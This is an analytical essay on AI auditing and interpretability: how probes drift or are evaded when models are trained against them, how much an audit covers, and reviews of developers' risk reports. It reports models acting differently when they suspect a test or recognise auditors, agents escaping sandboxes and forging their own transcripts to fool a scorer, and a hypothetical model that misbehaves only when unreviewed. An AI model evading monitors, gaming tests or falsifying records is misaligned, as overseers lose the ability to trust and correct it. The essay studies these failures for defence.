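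Across all the updates, probes for private information dropped by five points or more in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. The information was usually still there, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss. Duan also tried a repair that realigns the new activations with the old ones without using labels, and it fixed all 111 of the tested cases that needed fixing.

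Longer training can degrade probes further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted partway through a model's training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 more steps. Realignment restored their access to the information the model stored. Another training objective in the same paper removed the information itself, so even newly fitted probes lost accuracy.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed dictionary to a model throughout reinforcement learning. By the end, only about 72% of the features active in either the original or the trained model were active in both. The dictionary's reconstruction error barely rose, so an auditor who checked only that number would have noticed little. The features drifted most in the last layers.

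Probes can keep working after a model is updated. Companies often make small reasoning models by *distillation*, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes fitted before distillation still worked afterwards, even though the models' representations had rotated. A change in representations therefore doesn't prove that a probe has failed, and an auditor has to test the probe on labelled examples to find out. The study excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the available ones had hardly changed during that training.

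Drift makes evasion harder to diagnose. Suppose the company trains B with a probe penalty and the probe later misses half the cases it used to catch. The penalty may have caused this, or the same training might have caused it without the penalty. The company could help distinguish these by training a control copy on the same data without the penalty and testing the same probe on it. If the probe fails equally on both copies, ordinary drift is the likelier cause and refitting may be enough. If it fails only on the penalised copy, the company has reason to distrust the penalty, and perhaps other probes for the same property. Without a control, the company could mistake evasion for drift, refit the probe and continue.

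### Is a blanket ban justified?

By 2026, few people on either side of the debate defended a simple rule. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February, concedes that a model trained through a probe in the obvious way will learn to fool it. The company proposes methods that avoid "fighting backprop", its phrase for trying to block what the training data pushes the model to learn. For instance, if the data rewards talking like a pirate and the developer removes the pirate direction from each weight update, the model eventually finds another way to represent pirate talk. Goodfire wants to choose which lessons a model takes from each example, and reports that some of its methods have kept working under substantial training so far.

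Nanda, whose replies to critics appear in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, objects to treating internals as a special case. All alignment training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers conventionally accept this for outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internals. Internals might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it believed someone was watching. In the invoice case, a reward based on internals could at least distinguish A from B when a reviewer is present and the two produce the same outputs.

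Bronson Schoen replies in the same discussion that internals are a special case because training on them leaves nothing further to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any method that helps performance unless someone has proved that it causes hiding, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many instruments, and that a linear probe may fail while a nonlinear probe, or a probe for another concept, still works. He adds that outsiders could easily test whether a method causes hiding.

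Schoen is right about the burden of proof, but the experiments so far support Nanda's narrower point that one instrument can fail while another still works. The fixed probes in the September study stopped tracking behaviour, but fresh ones still detected harmfulness. How far this extends depends on how easily a model can hide a feature without harming its own reasoning. The parts of a chess program that choose a move need the king's position, so the program can hardly hide it from them. B needs to represent the reviewer only well enough to make one choice, so it has more room to encode the fact differently. A method that reads something the model relies on for much of its work should therefore be harder to evade than a probe for an incidental sign. Nobody can measure this reliably yet, so a developer would have to test it for each property.

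Byrnes argues that human compassion works like training on internals, since the brain produces a reward when a person merely believes that a friend is suffering. Yet people don't generally lose the ability to form that belief. He thinks this is because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what the person wants without directly changing the belief that triggered it. An ordinary language model has no such separation. The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* partly provides it, because the reward changes the trained model but not the copy that the probe reads. But Byrnes also points out that people do find ways around their social instincts, for instance by directing their attention elsewhere, which suggests that separation doesn't prevent all evasion.

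*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026) is the most favourable to training on internal signals. It argues that current methods only define which outputs count as good, and that the most promising way to align these systems will resemble training on interpretability. It also warns that doing this carelessly could destroy developers' ability to interpret a model without any lasting progress on alignment.

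### When a test belongs in training

MacDermott's example favours keeping every test out of training. One reply is that a developer ultimately wants an aligned model, and preserving a test is only a means to that. Training on a test makes it less informative but may also make aligned models more common. If training on the test in the example made it worthless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% it gets by rejecting models that fail, and it wouldn't have to discard any. If the share rose only to 20%, the developer would be much worse off.

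The reply also makes a case for using a reading early in training, while the model is too weak to evade it. The reading could then steer the model towards good dispositions before others become fixed, although it would be little use for testing the finished model. It is an open question whether models' values do become fixed in this way.

The best arrangement may be to train on one measure and hold back another for testing. Suppose training on the first raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, and the second is as accurate as the original test. A model that passes the second then has a 79% chance of being aligned. But if the two measures share most of their blind spots, training on the first could leave aligned models only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the second. The chance would then be 46%, below the 50% the developer would get by training on neither and using one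 test at the end.

### Choosing what to hold out

The held-out measure therefore has to fail on different models from the measure used in training. A second probe may not be enough. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on separate samples, and the probes' coefficients were fairly different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (where 1 means the same direction). But all ten learned from the same kind of comments, at the same layer, with labels from the same classifier, so any error in those labels would affect all of them.

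Goodfire suggests using fast tools in training and slower, more thorough ones in release audits. Training involves checking an enormous number of texts, which suits probes and sparse autoencoders. A release audit happens once, so it can use methods such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate for a long time. The company admits that this division has a limit, because the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information. If a model stopped fitting that assumption, several tools could fail together. Behavioural tests don't depend on it, so the invoice company should hold back some night batches as well as some probes.

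A developer can also measure how much detection methods overlap. It could take models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, train them against one method, and record how much of the behaviour disappears and how much worse each of the other methods becomes at finding what is left. A method that keeps working is a good candidate for the release audit. The results might differ for dispositions that arise by accident, but even a rough measurement would be better than assuming that differently named methods are independent.

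Because probe readings drift, the developer needs to hold out labelled examples, not just a finished probe, so that it can fit a new probe to the final model. If the training team uses the result to adjust the next run, the developer also needs a different held-out measure for its next release.

If a company does want to train on internals, the safest approach on present evidence is to use the score as a reward, read it from a frozen copy of the model, and choose a task where the honest answer earns at least as much reward as the dishonest one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also recommends accurate detectors and a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. It supports such training more for careless work and cheating on tasks than for scheming, in which a model deliberately and secretly works against its developers. According to the essay, a company that catches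 a model scheming should probably just not deploy it.

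## How much must an audit cover before selection amounts to control?

A company can screen out only the models whose problems its auditors detect. Suppose the auditors examine ten candidates and reject three, and the company releases the best of the remaining seven. The company has selected a model, but whether it controls what its models are disposed to do depends on what problems the auditors could have missed in those seven.

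*Coverage* is the share of relevant dispositions, situations and models in which an audit could detect any fault that existed. AuditBench measures accuracy, or how often an agent finds behaviours from a list of 14, whereas coverage also depends on what the list leaves out. A farmer who chooses every bull but breeds only for milk yield may still end up with lame cows. Similarly, a developer controls its models' dispositions only if it can keep any disposition it would reject out of the models people use, even one it never thought to look for.

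Coverage has four parts: which dispositions an auditor could recognise, which situations the auditor examines the model in, how much of the model's computation the tools explain, and which models get audited.

### Dispositions and situations

An auditor can miss a disposition because no one has described it. A probe needs labelled examples, and even an open-ended investigator follows up only what looks odd. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an advanced AI system would work against human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An auditor therefore has no agreed list of dispositions to check and no way to know whether a list is complete.

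An auditor can at least count situations. If model B wrongly pays one invoice in 10,000, they need to test about 30,000 randomly chosen invoices for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. At a company that processes a million invoices a day, B would make it about 100 times a day. The figure of 30,000 assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones in every way that affects B's behavior. B makes the mistake only when no one will review the batch, so the test would have to reproduce that condition too.

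Even the auditor's identity can affect how a model behaves. In August 2026, the nonprofit AI laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The researchers changed the user's identity but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI laboratories, who are also the people most likely to run a developer's audits. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

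Krywko also reports a disagreement about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's work without giving it signs that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't help evaluators anticipate new problems. Chiodo's method would work for B once someone had given B a night batch, but by then B might have paid some duplicates. Addressing Steinhardt's concern requires testing situations that haven't happened yet, where the model may detect signs of a test.

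Interpretability can help with this by changing what the model believes about its situation, as in the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that without steering, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios and said it suspected a test in over 80% of them. Some steering directions raised the rate of misbehaviour to 8% or 9%, though under most settings it stayed between 0% and 5%. Random directions had no such effect. Even the highest rate with steering was no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11%. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles. Steering let the audit cover situations that prompts alone could not, but only along the one dimension the researchers had thought to vary.

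Companies can also leave gaps in the records they search. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company noticed them in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

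The second search is much better evidence than the first. A more careful reading of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have uncovered the fourth incident, because the evidence for it was outside that set. But both searches look for signs of internet access, so neither would find a model that did careless or dishonest work entirely inside its sandbox.

### Computation and models

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's computation a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures by replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the drop in performance on a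 linear scale, which made it look small. Raising the prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing power. The estimate is old, and it is also rough because, as Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied, the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly.

An auditor using such an SAE also wouldn't necessarily miss 90% of the dispositions. The unexplained part might consist mostly of spelling habits and obscure facts, or it might include the check for a reviewer. Reading neurons directly avoids reconstruction error, but the audit still misses whatever the unread neurons encode. Goodfire's largest published example comes from a model with trillions of weights, but Henry notes that the company calls the example a hand-picked slice and hasn't begun full audits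 at that scale.

Coverage also depends on which models are examined. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, with a short section on other models. It covers the period up to July 15, before the release of Opus 5. Including Model 2 matters because an internal model can write code and run experiments for months without any customer using it, and Anthropic's policy usually allows temporary internal use before an audit is complete. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities and conduct in AI systems. The pilot assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16.

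An audit of a released model doesn't cover the versions that customers make from it. A short round of fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model give malicious answers on other subjects, and ordinary fine-tuning can stop a probe from working. Other developers' systems are even harder to audit. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has public weights, so anyone may inspect it, but Henry points out that inspecting a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes a lot of computing power.

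Some invented numbers show how gaps in the four parts combine. Suppose auditors could recognise 80% of the dispositions that matter. Their situations would bring out 70% of those, their tools could read 90% of what came out, and they audit models that do half of the company's AI work. If the gaps are independent, the chance of catching a fault is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 25%

Perfecting the tools would raise this to 28%, while auditing every model would raise it to 50%. In practice the parts overlap, because examining a model's internals can sometimes reveal a tendency even where the model behaves well. Still, a company that employs excellent interpretability researchers but audits only its flagship product has probably put its effort in the wrong place.

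### A blind spot that more tests don't remove

Developers often respond to an imperfect test by adding another. Suppose 10% of candidates are aligned, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass each test. If the tests are independent, a model that passes two has a 90% chance of being aligned. Now suppose that half of the misaligned models that pass a test, or 5% of all misaligned models, have a fault that none of the developer's tests can detect, perhaps because they behave badly only in a situation that no test includes. Each of the other misaligned models has about a 5.3% chance of passing any given test by luck, independently of its other results.

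| Out of 1,000 models | Aligned | Misaligned, detectable | Misaligned, undetectable | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 855 | 45 | 10% |
| Pass one test | 90 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Pass two tests | 81 | 2.4 | 45 | 63% |
| Pass three tests | 72.9 | 0.1 | 45 | 62% |
| Pass ten tests | 34.9 | 0 | 45 | 44% |

The first test gives the same result as before, so the developer would have no warning of the problem. The second raises the share of aligned models to 63% instead of 90%. The third slightly lowers the share, because the earlier tests have already removed almost every misaligned model it could catch, and it still rejects a tenth of the aligned ones. After ten tests, the share is lower than it was after one.

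About 92% of the models that reach the third test pass it, but nearly four in five of those that fail are aligned. The developer might easily mistake the high pass rate for strong agreement between methods.

More accurate tests of the same kind would not help much either. If the tests never rejected an aligned model and caught every detectable fault, 100 aligned and 45 misaligned models would pass, so 69% of the passing models would be aligned. To reach 90%, the developer would have to cut the undetectable share of misaligned models from 5% to about 1.2%. To reach 99%, it could leave at most one of the 900 misaligned models undetectable.

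A less accurate test can be more useful if it has a different blind spot. If the third test used another method and caught half of the 45, 22.5 would remain, and 76% of the models that passed would be aligned. Better training helps even more. If 90% of candidates were aligned before the audit, a 5% blind spot would leave only 5 undetectable models for every 900 aligned ones, before counting any rejected by mistake. A developer can therefore get a good outcome despite a serious gap in the audit, but that outcome would be mostly due to training, and the developer needs some evidence about the base rate that doesn't come from the same audit.

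### Checking every feature

The most demanding standard would eliminate the blind spot by having researchers list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of this field, has called this *enumerative safety*. An incomplete list can support a claim that the model has a feature for deceiving users, but to claim that it has none, the auditor has to know that the list is complete.

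The obvious difficulty is that SAEs leave much of a model unexplained, so an audit based on them would be incomplete. The feature labels also have to be right, since a dangerous feature could have an innocent-sounding label. An auditor checking millions of features would have to rely on AI systems to review most of them, so the guarantee would be no better than those systems' judgement.

Model B's features for "duplicate", "someone will check this" and "pay" are all harmless, and model A may have the same three. B's fault is in how its weights connect them, so an auditor who approved every feature separately would approve B. Checking the connections as well is a much larger task, because a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and B's habit involves three features. Most pairs have no meaningful connection, which would shorten the search considerably, but proving that a model is safe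 would still take much more than a list of its features.

### Can an auditor tell two mechanisms apart?

Even if researchers had the complete computation, they would still need a way to recognise which parts were dangerous. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, considers whether this is always possible. Its example is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what a set of sensors will show. An action may lead to good readings because things went well or because someone tampered with the sensors. These different mechanisms produce the same output, much as A and B both flag a duplicate, A because it is a duplicate and B because someone will check.

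ARC's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number n is prime picks another number a and checks whether

aⁿ = a (mod n)

where "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Every prime passes for every a. So do a few composite numbers, known as Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its three factors, all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same result for a prime and for 561, but for different reasons.

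False passes that are rare overall can become common once the developer wants something else too. Of the numbers up to 10,000 that pass for every a, 1,229 are prime and 7 are Carmichael numbers, so the test looks more than 99% reliable. But the only passing numbers between 10 and 10,000 that end in 5 are 1,105 and 2,465, and neither is prime. A company that wants a model that passes its audit and is also unusually cheap to run may be making a similar search, since B's fault made it cheap to run.

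Better tests exist, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which also examines the steps on the way to the Fermat result. For 561 and a = 2, the calculation reaches 67, whose square leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could have that property. An auditor who inspected the calculation could therefore show that 561 is composite, but only by knowing what to look for. ARC observes that humanity had the Fermat test for many years before it had a robust one, and no obvious procedure turns the first into the second.

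Interpretability can't help if there is no efficient way to distinguish two mechanisms. Researchers might understand every step in some sense and still be unable to tell tampering from success. ARC had no example of this when it published the post, because someone had found a way to distinguish the mechanisms in every case it knew of. The post's author still put the chance that a general theorem strong enough to rule out sensor tampering is true at only about 20%, partly because such a theorem would have consequences throughout mathematics.

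The result limits guarantees but gives little reason to doubt ordinary audits. An auditor can separate A from B by weakening the reviewer feature. ARC also suggests fallbacks in case the theorem is false, such as making sensors so hard to fool that tampering takes more work than the intended task. The invoice company could similarly have a separate system match payments against purchase orders, whatever B is disposed to do.

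### One layer among several

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He had once believed it was the only realistic way to do so, because a clever enough model can say anything, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. He came to think that this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss some features and mislabel others, and researchers have no record of what a model is really computing to check an explanation against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that something as important as deception would be in the cleaner part, but he isn't sure.

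Nanda's argument is mainly that it is hard to prove a negative. An auditor who explains 99% of a model and finds no deception can't tell whether there is any in the remaining 1%. Nanda therefore expects interpretability to be better at demonstrating misalignment than at ruling it out. He thinks no current method will offer high reliability for systems much smarter than people, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. This is part of his general scepticism about being very confident in any complex system. He makes an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of automated researchers, which he doesn't feel able to predict.

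He still wants developers to use interpretability. Henry quotes him calling it "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", which adds value as long as it carries some signal and its errors don't coincide with those of other methods. In the blind-spot example, a white-box test that catches half of the models the behavioural tests miss is useful even if it is otherwise mediocre, while one that misses the same models as those tests is nearly useless, however accurate it looks.

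An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, goes further, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially if they want to counter deceptive alignment. AuditBench gives this view some support, since good black-box tools often beat white-box ones there. The Sonnet 4.5 case counts against it, because subtracting a direction from the model's activations was easier than writing test scenarios that a strong model can't recognise as tests.

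Nanda's argument depends on the layers failing on different models. A developer would have to measure whether they do, as it would when choosing what to hold out of training.

### The laboratories change direction

The people best placed to pursue full explanation have mostly turned to more immediate goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main aim. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, its own and others', and found that most techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. SAEs still had substantial error, with no sign of it going away. Self-repair was another problem. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard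 to tell what the disabled part was doing.

The team now starts from a task with a measurable result, such as finding a planted goal, and tries the simplest method first. Its standard example is the work on Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting a direction derived from one pair of prompts worked as well as anything obtained from SAEs. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still rates SAEs highly for discovering things no one was looking for, which is the part of coverage where probes are weakest.

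In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic worried that demanding a practical payoff within ten years steers researchers away from the open-ended curiosity behind major scientific discoveries, and complained that much of the field no longer aspires to solve misalignment. Others answered that most progress comes from limited improvements, and that these can reduce risk a great deal. The two sides are partly discussing different levels of coverage. Small improvements can help an audit catch a larger share of faults, but they are unlikely to prove that none remain. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now regards the most ambitious version of the project as probably dead.

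Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two priorities are catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Part of the reason is that black-box evidence is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team has also spent more time investigating incidents, often to find out what the model was thinking when it acted.

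This is a sensible response to a shortage of time, and it should produce better gates soon. But it means two leading teams are not counting on achieving enumerative safety before the models that would need it arrive. Goodfire's work on neurons is more encouraging, because full explanation may look less remote if most neurons in frontier models turn out to be readable, though someone would still have to work out what the neurons do together. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

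### A review from outside

Anthropic's August risk report shows what a developer is prepared to claim with present methods. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely" in the models covered. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that the expected harm is low, but not that such misalignment is unlikely.

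METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

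The reviewers accepted the conclusion largely because the model couldn't do much damage. Such a model is fairly safe whether or not anyone has read its internals correctly, so this reason has nothing to do with selecting dispositions. It also weakens as models become more capable, and audits would have to improve at the same pace to keep the overall risk from rising.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the claims, but they couldn't examine Mythos 5 for faults that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR expects different terms in future, now that Anthropic has announced that outside evaluators will get more access. According to Krywko, Chiodo thinks access to data isn't enough, because auditors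 with a million documents and no one to talk to can't get anything done. He also fears that evaluators with desks inside the company will become too friendly with its staff to criticise it.

### An investigation without the model

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a much less complete examination. OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandboxes during a hacking benchmark, and staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, who quotes METR's report, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

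The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents believed a scorer would read them and had researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found successful forgeries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91 pages, and OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either.

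The investigators therefore had a record of what the agents wrote and did in one set of situations. They couldn't change a prompt and rerun the main model, as AISI did with Mythos 5 after its own incident. They also couldn't test whether the model would have stopped if it had been certain the target was real, or look for the same tendency in other work. METR's president described the incident to a US Senate subcommittee in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), so lawmakers were also relying on an account put together without access to the model.

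Interpretability might not have settled much. DeepMind's team had warned that existing techniques struggle with long episodes of agents acting in complex environments, and Henry agrees that the tools for reading such episodes are young. But a developer that withdraws a dangerous model can at least keep an attempt possible by storing a secured copy of the weights, along with the prompts and settings needed to reproduce the incident. Running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading that instead, as Henry suggests for closed models, would be a poor substitute here because it can't reveal another model's dispositions, though it might show which concepts the inputs contain.

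A simple chain-of-thought monitor might have helped more in this case. OpenAI's current system for reading agents' reasoning was not running at the time, but the company says it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What each level of coverage would let a developer claim

The levels below are cumulative, and each assumes that the developer has kept the audit separate from training.

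1. **Named faults in chosen situations.** The auditors test one model for particular dispositions, using prompts they have written. If they find a fault, the developer can reject the model with good reason. If they don't, it can claim only that they looked and found nothing.

2. **Known error rates.** The developer also runs the audit blind on models with planted faults and on sound copies. It can then state how often the audit catches faults of those kinds and choose between candidates on that basis. This is selection in the breeder's sense. It improves the odds, but it doesn't give the developer control over the faults it hasn't planted.

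3. **Real conditions and every model in use.** The auditors cover unreviewed work, long tasks and situations where nothing suggests a test. They examine internal models before anyone relies on them, and repeat the audit after each important update or fine-tune. The developer can claim that the faults on its list are rare in everything it operates.

4. **A measured blind spot.** The developer has good evidence that its methods fail on different models, and that they catch faults that arose by accident as well as planted ones. It can claim that faults missing from its list are probably rare too. Selection begins to amount to control at this level. In the example with 10% of candidates aligned, a developer that wanted 99% of the models it accepted to be aligned could miss no more than about one misaligned model in 900, even if it never rejected an aligned one.

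5. **A complete explanation.** The auditors can account for all of a model's relevant computation and distinguish its safe mechanisms from its dangerous ones. The developer can claim that the model has no dangerous disposition, even in situations no one has tried. This is what enumerative safety would have to deliver, including for combinations of harmless features.

6. **Other developers' systems.** Companies that together run nearly all powerful models reach at least the fourth level, and outsiders can check that they have. People could then claim some control over which dispositions spread among AI systems. A developer acting alone can't make that claim, however well it understands its own models.
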